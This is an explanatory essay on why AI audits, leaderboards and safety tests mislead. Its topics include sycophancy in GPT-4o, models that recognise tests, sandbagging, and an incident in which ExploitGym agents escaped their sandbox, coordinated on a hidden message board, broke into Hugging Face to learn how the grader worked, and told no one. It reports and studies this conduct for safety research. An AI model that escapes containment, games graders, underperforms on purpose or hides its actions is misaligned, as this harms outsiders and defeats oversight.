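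Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should judge the company as a whole, including its models, systems, computing hardware and decision-making. They insist that abstraction errors are not rare, but they base this on how AI companies work rather than on a count of misleading audits. A claim about a whole company, such as "this company manages its risks well", is also much vaguer and harder for others to check than "this model refused 98% of these requests". A narrow audit that clearly states its limits may be more useful than a broad one that rests largely on judgement.

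The 2021 disputes over the HireVue and pymetrics audits were about the gap between what the auditors examined and what was publicly claimed about the audits. HireVue's auditor, ORCAA, relied on documents and interviews. An auditor can use these to learn which harms people worry about and whether the company has considered them, but not to measure how the software scores different groups of applicants. Many employers would assume that an "audited" product had been tested for this and passed.

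At pymetrics, the disputed claim was about who had conducted the audit. Anyone who took "third-party audit" literally would have mistaken a joint project for an independent audit. The remedies also differ, because HireVue's readers needed to know what ORCAA had and hadn't tested, while pymetrics's readers needed to know who had paid for and written the study.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Even a test of the right product can mislead if it covers the wrong version. The best-known dispute of this kind concerned a leaderboard rather than a formal audit. On Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena, users type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each AI model a strength. A model with strength a beats one with strength b with probability a/(a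 + b), so a win against a strong opponent counts for more than a win against a weak one.

In late 2024, researchers at the AI company Cohere noticed that one of their models seemed to appear in fewer contests than its commercial rivals. They asked the organisers about it that November and learned that a few companies were testing several versions of their models in private. In December the organisers published a policy in which they promised to sample models consistently, but the researchers still saw differences and began a systematic study.

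Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and its Maverick model scored well on a leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes. Users soon found that the ranked version was not the one they could download. The votes were real, and the score may have fairly measured the ranked version, but a developer who chose Maverick because of that score got a different model.

The same month, the Cohere researchers and their co-authors published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which analysed about two million contests between 243 models from 42 providers. They counted as many as 27 private Meta models on the site in a single month before the release of Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the scores of all the models they tested, and nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one released to the public.

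Choosing the best of many private scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points too high, compared with about eight points if there were only three versions. In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real, but a reader who sees only the winning score can't tell how much.

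Companies can also use the votes and questions to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data from the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights received 30% between them. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% in an experiment, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Such gains on Arena-style questions may not carry over to work on a customer's legal documents or accounts.

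Several of the authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and would benefit from the changes they propose. They disclose this, credit the organisers with a valuable service, and accept that private testing has legitimate uses. Their main proposals are to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and to limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts a company made before getting a high one. But neither change would guarantee that the model on sale is the one that got the high score, so a leaderboard also needs to identify the exact version it tested.

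### The update that flattered its users

Assessors can test the right version and still miss a danger that their tests don't cover. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

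OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the checks before the release.

| Check | What it covered | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, conversation, personality, general usefulness | Results generally looked good, and no release test measured flattery |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | They were aimed at other dangers |
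| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model comes across in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

Because people tend to enjoy flattery, the good result in the user trial should have made OpenAI slightly more worried that the model was too flattering. Suppose that a balanced model has a 60% chance of doing well in such a trial and a flattering one has a 90% chance. If 20% of all updates are too flattering, then 27% of the updates that do well are too flattering. The result was still a fair sign that people liked the product.

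Training had a similar weakness. OpenAI had begun to reward the model for responses that users marked with a thumbs up. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the company had also made a version of the abstraction error. The problem was harder to see because OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings to test the model, so the trial favoured the same behaviour that training had rewarded.

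The danger was foreseeable. OpenAI staff had discussed flattery in GPT-4o for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But that research had not yet produced a test that a new model had to pass before release. People outside the company, and perhaps some inside it, could therefore take "it passed our tests" to cover a risk that OpenAI knew about but hadn't tested for.

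OpenAI saw the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for flattery, treat behaviour problems as possible grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early and to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

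This is OpenAI's own account, written within days, and the company called its explanation of the cause an early assessment. But OpenAI admits that managers went ahead despite the testers' unease, which a company concerned only with its image might have left out. Its promise to act on such unease will be hard to keep, because testers may often feel that something is slightly off about a model that turns out to be fine. OpenAI doesn't say how often that happens. If it stops every release that makes someone uneasy, it will have many false alarms. It could learn more by recording each warning and checking later which ones were right.

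### How quickly a result goes out of date

An assessment can cover the right product, version and risks when the assessor finishes, but stop doing so soon afterwards. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. If an auditor examines such a model once a year, at a random point between two updates, the next update will arrive about five weeks later on average. For the other nine-tenths of the year, people will be using versions the auditor never examined. The old result may still hold, since many updates change nothing that matters to safety, but the auditor has no evidence about which ones do.

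A system can also change while the model stays the same, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift". A company may give the model a new tool, connect it to a different search engine, let it remember past conversations, loosen a filter, or send some users' questions to another model. A chatbot with permission to send emails is much more dangerous than the same chatbot when it can only write them. Such changes can take effect quickly. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the flattery overnight by editing the standing instructions, and a careless edit could invalidate a good test result just as fast.

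New users, or new habits among existing ones, can make a result outdated even if the company changes nothing. OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than a year earlier, and that this hadn't been a main focus of its safety work. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one of every 1,000 personal conversations and one of every 100,000 others. If 1% of conversations are personal, it gives about two dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations. If that share grows to 20%, it gives about 21, even though its failure rate in each kind of conversation hasn't changed.

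All these changes matter even if a model behaves the same way in tests as in normal use, which is uncertain. They are also hard for outsiders to notice. Brundage and colleagues found that assessments of frontier models are usually one-off, and that companies often update their systems without giving outside assessors the access they need to check again. With an expiry condition, readers would know when to stop relying on a result, but only if somebody notices that the condition has been met.

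A company's decision-making and safety culture usually change more slowly than its software, so annual visits suit an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate better than a test of a model. The certificate can remain accurate while the company replaces every model it sells. Certified companies must promptly report changes that could affect their management system. NABCB's checklist gives examples such as new owners, managers and sites and major changes to processes, but doesn't mention new models.

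## Why can a model pass a safety test and still be unsafe?

A model may do things in use that it never did in a safety test, even if the assessor tested the exact version people use and nobody changed it afterwards. Many safety reports nonetheless conclude that a model will not do something in use because it did not do it in the test. That conclusion is justified only if the test measures the right thing, draws out the model's full ability and resembles real use, and the model does not recognise it as a test.

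### From the test to real use

Suppose a developer wants to show that an AI agent that pays a company's invoices will never move money without permission. The developer might ask the agent 1,000 times to steal and count the refusals. The agent could refuse every time and still make an unauthorised payment when nobody has mentioned stealing and the payment would be a quick way to finish its work.

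*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes how some harm assessments measure the wrong thing. They search for terms such as "self-harm", and so treat a public health campaign like a person in crisis. Keyword searches also miss harmful content that uses other words, so the same test can produce both false alarms and false assurance.

The second condition matters whenever a pass is meant to show that the model *can't* do something. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Better tools or more time can also turn failure into success. A model may even underperform on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging".

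Schwartz and Waters focus mainly on the third condition. People phrase requests in ways no tester expected, use software for jobs nobody planned, and trust some answers too much and others too little. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method, leave most of this out. Schwartz and Waters compare current testing to a clinical trial, which measures what a drug does under controlled conditions. They also want something like epidemiology, to track side effects across many workplaces over time. Their paper promotes a forum that would run large trials for sponsors, and it describes a plan more than results. But they are right that an "11% hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows 11% of what, for whom and under which conditions.

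If the four conditions are independent and an assessor is 90% sure of each, they should be only 66% sure that all four hold. If one doesn't hold, the model isn't necessarily dangerous, but passing the test is weaker evidence that it is safe. A bad result is still informative, because an agent that steals in a poorly designed test has at least shown that it can steal.

### BenchRisk, a benchmark for benchmarks

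McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, reviewed the public documents of 26 popular benchmarks. They listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who are deciding whether to use a model, and 196 precautions against these failures. Their rating system, BenchRisk, gives a benchmark points for the precautions its developers take.

Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1 and starts with a likelihood of 1, because the researchers assume it will happen unless the benchmark's makers have done something about it. Each precaution cuts the severity, the likelihood or both. For example, a benchmark is less reliable if developers can run it as often as they like, and this failure has a severity of 0.8. Restricting the number of runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and the benchmark receives the difference,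 0.56 points. The researchers add up the points in five areas and convert each total to a scale on which 100 means the benchmark's makers have dealt with every known failure.

| Area | Average score of the 26 benchmarks | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Longevity | 12 | Developers can run the benchmark without limit |
| Comprehensiveness | 40 | The task is too broad for the questions to cover |
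| Correctness | 46 | A language model wrote the questions, which may favour some models |
| Intelligibility | 48 | Readers see a score without its margin of error |
| Consistency | 54 | The grader performs poorly |

Longevity measures whether a benchmark stays useful over time, and 20 of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or less. Academics usually publish their questions so that others can repeat their work, and developers may then train models on those questions, deliberately or by accident. The highest scorer, AILuminate, averaged 74 and keeps its grader private, but secrecy also makes a test harder for outsiders to check.

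Averages hide weak spots in these scores, as they do in others. WinoGrande scored 86 for consistency but only 4 for longevity, and its average of 51 still put it in third place. McGregor and colleagues therefore also publish each benchmark's lowest score, which is 51 for AILuminate and 44 or less for all the others.

BenchRisk has some of the same problems as the risk scores organisations use elsewhere. Its severities and reductions are expert estimates. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The paper discloses that one of the researchers helped to create AILuminate. In future, benchmark makers will be able to score their own benchmarks without supplying evidence, and although they know their work best, they also have a reason to score it generously.

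A BenchRisk score measures precautions, and nobody has yet shown that benchmarks with high scores mislead fewer people. The researchers compared longevity scores with how fast models improved on seven benchmarks, but they considered seven too few to support a conclusion. The catalogue is more useful than the ranking, because a buyer can check which of the 57 failures would matter for their decision.

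### How often do models suspect a test?

The fourth condition has become harder to meet. Evaluation awareness is a model's belief, correct or not, that it is probably being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

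This figure shows that the model's reasoning nearly always included the possibility of a test. It doesn't show that the model was sure it was being tested, or that it acted differently as a result. The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the same suspicion appears in its reasoning in real use.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 2% of the tasks it believes are real, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 5% of real tasks, it will do harm in 0.08% of test runs and 1.9% of real tasks, so harm will be about 24 times as common in real tasks as in the test. If it is equally suspicious in both settings, even if it suspects everything, the two rates will be the same and the test will be a good guide.

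A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also leave testers with much less evidence than they think. If 1,000 runs produce no failures but the model suspected a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. By the rule of three, testers could then rule out only failure rates above about 7.5% for an unsuspecting model, at 95% confidence, compared with rates above 0.3% if all 1,000 runs had counted.

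According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic used tools that examine a model's internal activity to review transcripts from its automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested seemed to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

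The 43% is in one way more worrying than AISI's 96%, because it is about what the model did and not only what it considered. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed. A model that suspects it is being tested might become more careful because someone is watching, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also become less careful because nothing real is at stake, which would make it look more dangerous than it is.

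Counting how often a model mentions being tested doesn't reliably show how often it recognizes a test. Opus 4.6, an earlier Claude model, did better than its predecessor on this measure. But *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment* quotes Anthropic's warning that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

OpenAI has the same problem. It has acknowledged that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The company monitors its models during training and internal use, and has AI agents look for misbehaviour.

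### Does suspicion change what models do?

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. A model acted covertly more often when the researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test, and less often when they inserted such reasoning into other cases. This is good evidence that the reasoning itself affected behaviour, but it explained only part of the behaviour, and the researchers don't fully know why. One possibility is that the model still recognises the test after the words are deleted.

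In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported a related but weaker effect. They gave frontier models the same tasks but changed who the user appeared to be. When the user seemed to work at an AI lab, the models gave more cautious answers, and their reasoning was longer and more critical. The average differences were small, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

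The study varied the user, not whether the model was being tested, but it still matters for testing because lab employees run many of the tests and may see a slightly more careful model than the public does. The small average effect is only partly reassuring, because the average would also be small if the user's identity made no difference in 99 tasks but turned a refusal into dangerous help in the hundredth. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but that this is no longer visible in newer models.

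Other models have behaved badly while suspecting a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned being tested more often than any model Apollo had seen before. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, Muse Spark mentioned Apollo by name in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning traps that tempt a model to misbehave. The model still took covert actions and deliberately underperformed.

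A model's mistaken suspicion that it is in a simulation can itself be dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, exceeded the limits of its task in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test in 2026 and affected real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were simulated.

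Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so mistaken belief doesn't explain all of its attacks. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. This will cause some false alarms, because a model may be playing along with an obvious fiction, but the alternative is to excuse any misconduct by a model that claims the situation isn't real.

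Models newer than Mythos 5 have behaved better in tests. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.2 as posing a low risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. But it also acknowledged, as cheema notes, that evaluation awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety.

Newer models may behave better in safety tests because they are better trained or because they are better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed in October about which explanation accounted for the improvement in newer models. A low rate of misconduct can't settle this, because both explanations predict it. Researchers would need to compare a model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't.

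Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors should also sample how a model behaves when it has no cues that it is being observed. Steinhardt was unconvinced by random sampling of real interactions because it doesn't reveal new problems before they happen. Samples of real use avoid the artificial set-up of a test, but if a harm occurs once in a million conversations, the sample will probably miss it until someone has suffered.

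### When a test becomes too easy

If a model fails a task that is easier than the dangerous one, the developer has good evidence that it can't do the dangerous one either. Once the model succeeds at nearly all the tasks in an ability test, the test is "saturated" and no longer provides this evidence. The model may still be unable to do the dangerous task, which may be much harder than anything in the test.

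This happens to outside testers too. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier AI research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic.

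Three months later, METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR used a small number of its own tests only as a supplement. In November, it described Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, relying mainly on one task of its own, another questionnaire and another interview. Company information can be better evidence than an easy test, since employees see the model do real work every day. But an outsider who depends on it is less likely to discover something the company has missed.

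### The survey of 16 employees

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is the best-documented case of a developer replacing saturated tests with staff judgement. Anthropic wanted to rule out that the model could automate AI research, an ability that would have required stricter safeguards. But the model had saturated most of the automated tests, and Anthropic acknowledged that they "no longer provide useful evidence" for this purpose (quoted in *The Memo*, 2026). Staff estimates of how much the model raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

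Anthropic relied primarily on an internal survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines in detail. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have answered "unlikely", and the result would have seemed reassuring.

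Five of the 16 participants first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But following up only on the worrying answers corrects mistakes in only one direction. If any of the other 11 had misread the question and given too low an answer, the follow-up would not have caught the mistake.

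METR also doubted that employees can judge such things accurately, given its experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity. It questioned whether ruling out full automation was enough, because research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, but it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the fact that, after months of public use, no one had credibly reported that the model had automated any dangerous field. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it released the model. The survey therefore gave false assurance even though its conclusion was probably right.

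Anthropic responded with more evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it. METR dropped two criticisms from an updated review because it also expected the company to correct its description of the survey. It recommended that future surveys have more participants, neutral wording and an answer such as "very unlikely", defined as a chance below 1%. It also suggested tracking signs of faster progress directly, such as how efficiently new training methods use computing power.

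### What would have counted as a fail?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of the "system cards" that developers publish with new models, made a similar complaint about the release. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic could safely release the model under its existing safeguards, but thought that the system for deciding this had broken down and that other developers' systems were worse.

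*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's risk ratings as "a function of vibes", though they mostly led to good decisions. In one example, teams worked on biological problems with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but asked what result would have crossed it. Unless a developer specifies this in advance, readers can't tell whether any result would have changed the decision.

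Comparisons with earlier models don't fully solve the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 argued that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on biology and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. The first argument is much weaker than the second because modest differences can add up over successive models. For example, eight successive improvements of 10% more than double a model's ability.

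Mowshowitz tentatively accepted that the risk from misalignment was still low, but strongly disagreed with Anthropic about AI research. For Opus 5.5, the company had pointed out that its internal measures didn't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Shortly before the release of Mythos 5.2, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The central estimate is just below a doubling, but the range extends well above it, so the estimate can't show which side of the threshold the model is on. Whether it supports Anthropic therefore depends on whether the developer must show that the model is below the threshold or a critic must show that it is above.

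Anthropic's broader answer to its critics is that its conclusions don't depend on tests alone. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) also bases its case on misalignment on experience with earlier models, an examination of how the company trained the current ones, and monitoring of their use inside the company. Anthropic lists as one limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

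Several kinds of evidence are better than one, provided that a single mistake can't undermine them all, but here one might. If earlier models also recognised their tests, their good results are doubtful for the same reason. Monitoring avoids part of this problem because it covers real work, but it is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties that allow monitors to catch a misbehaving model and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

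In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Mythos 5 targeted real people in a test that AISI had set up to measure the model's hacking skills, not to find out whether it would respect limits.

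## Can a safety test cause harm, and can AI systems help to investigate it?

Like Mythos 5, AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skills harmed outsiders. In July 2026, hundreds of them got out of an environment that OpenAI believed was isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Three outside researchers later investigated, and they used AI to do most of the reading because there was far more evidence than they could read themselves.

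### A test with the safeguards off

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it has broken in. OpenAI runs such tests before it releases a model, to decide which safeguards the model needs. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it turns off the filters that normally block hacking because they would hide what the model can do.

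This makes the result more informative but the test more dangerous. After the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than 100-fold when it runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Even a reduction that large might not prevent every attack in a large test. If these protections cut the share of agents that attack from one in 100 to one in 10,000, a test with 30,000 agents would still include about three attackers.

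With the filters off, outsiders' safety depended mainly on containing the agents. OpenAI ran them in "sandboxes", virtual computers meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. But the agents could still reach an internal service that supplied them with software and was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had tested and validated the sandbox. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the service.

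The reasoning behind this set-up was close to circular. OpenAI wanted to learn how good its models were at exploiting flaws in software, but the sandbox was safe only if they couldn't exploit any flaws in the software containing them. A tester can't be sure that the containment will hold before knowing the result of the test.

Containment can also fail because of a simple configuration mistake. In another post, OpenAI describes a hacking test run by Irregular, an outside firm that tests OpenAI's models. The test was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but Irregular misconfigured it and the models could get online.

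### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's two accounts give the following sequence.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the software service |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using this improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advises that it need not stop |
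| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the service, and OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it and rebuilds it |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents get online again and set up a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in by an unknown attacker |
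| 19–20 July | An alert about something else leads OpenAI to discover that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. By then the agents had run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised what had happened.

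In early July, OpenAI treated the crash as a security fault in one service. It blocked the route the agents had used and removed the exposed credentials. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The managers running the response didn't know how significant the messages were. They fixed the service but didn't change the agents' behaviour, and the agents found another way out within about a day of the restart.

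OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, but wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI also says it used what it learned from the investigation to make its monitoring better at spotting this kind of behaviour.

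### What the agents were trying to do

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 used the message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

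Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, so that they could fool it. Early news reports described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They had also read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that a grader would check how they had obtained the flag.

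OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check. The agents could have got a perfect score with the flags they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores. OpenAI agrees, though it puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions online.

The test was therefore also a poor measure of the skill it was designed for. If the agents had handed in their flags, OpenAI might have concluded that its models could exploit every flaw in ExploitGym, including some that nobody can exploit. The score would have been wrong, even though the agents' real hacking ability was alarming.

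Impossible tasks seem to have been a large part of the cause. ExploitGym's makers didn't include them on purpose, but they estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited with the intended flaw. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An impossible task only lowers the score in most benchmarks, but here it gave persistent agents a reason to look for another way to pass.

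The agents detected that they were being tested, and often identified Hugging Face as unrelated to their assignment. Some refused to take part, but none told OpenAI about the attack and only a handful considered doing so, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*. These agents attacked a real company to do well in a test, although awareness of being tested can make a model more careful.

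### What the investigators could examine

On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, were assessing how its models had behaved. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, who worked as a contractor for METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Their 91-page report and OpenAI's own 37-page report both came out on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

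OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions they had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether ExploitGym itself contributed, a question that OpenAI added

This left out the first warnings in May, and the days after 13 July, when agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. It also left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how the company investigated and planned to fix the problem.

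Only a day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR had published a list of what a full investigation needs. The Decoder's summary of that list lets us compare what METR wanted with what the team got.

| What METR wanted | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
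| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, as training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI had blocked access to the research model and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from changing one condition at a time to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Their claim that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat is therefore based on transcripts rather than an experiment.

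They also didn't examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such warnings. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI's report contained little reflection on the company's own decisions and safety culture. The public therefore knows much more about what the agents did wrong than about what people did.

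### Was the investigation independent?

Critics said that no other industry would call this an independent investigation, and that OpenAI got credit for openness while keeping control. OpenAI chose the dates, held the data, supplied the AI that analysed it, and could remove from the report anything that wasn't already public. It could also decline to invite the same people next time.

The private version of the report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI used its power to redact and allowed 30 of these quotations in the public version, so the authors paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details about how it had trained and used the research model. The report opens by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The agreement required this statement to reflect what the authors believed, so its wording would have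 warned readers if a serious dispute had remained unresolved. Readers still have to trust the authors' view of what was important.

Wijk and colleagues concede part of the criticism. They write that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. Whether an auditor can be independent of a company that pays it is a separate problem. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

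The investigators also praise OpenAI for answering questions readily and call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. Such a sample would make attackers look more common than they were. For the third visit, OpenAI added 1,196 transcripts, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators already had some of these.

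The investigators then checked how complete the new set of transcripts was by trying to trace 100 random messages from the board to their authors. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity. OpenAI calls the investigation independent and says it informed the company's own analysis.

Pressure from OpenAI would tend to make the report milder, so there is good reason to believe the findings that are very embarrassing for the company. Those findings don't show that matters outside the report's scope were in order. The report states its limits clearly, but anyone who takes "independent investigation" to mean that outsiders have checked OpenAI's decisions or its repairs has been falsely reassured.

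### Why AI did most of the reading

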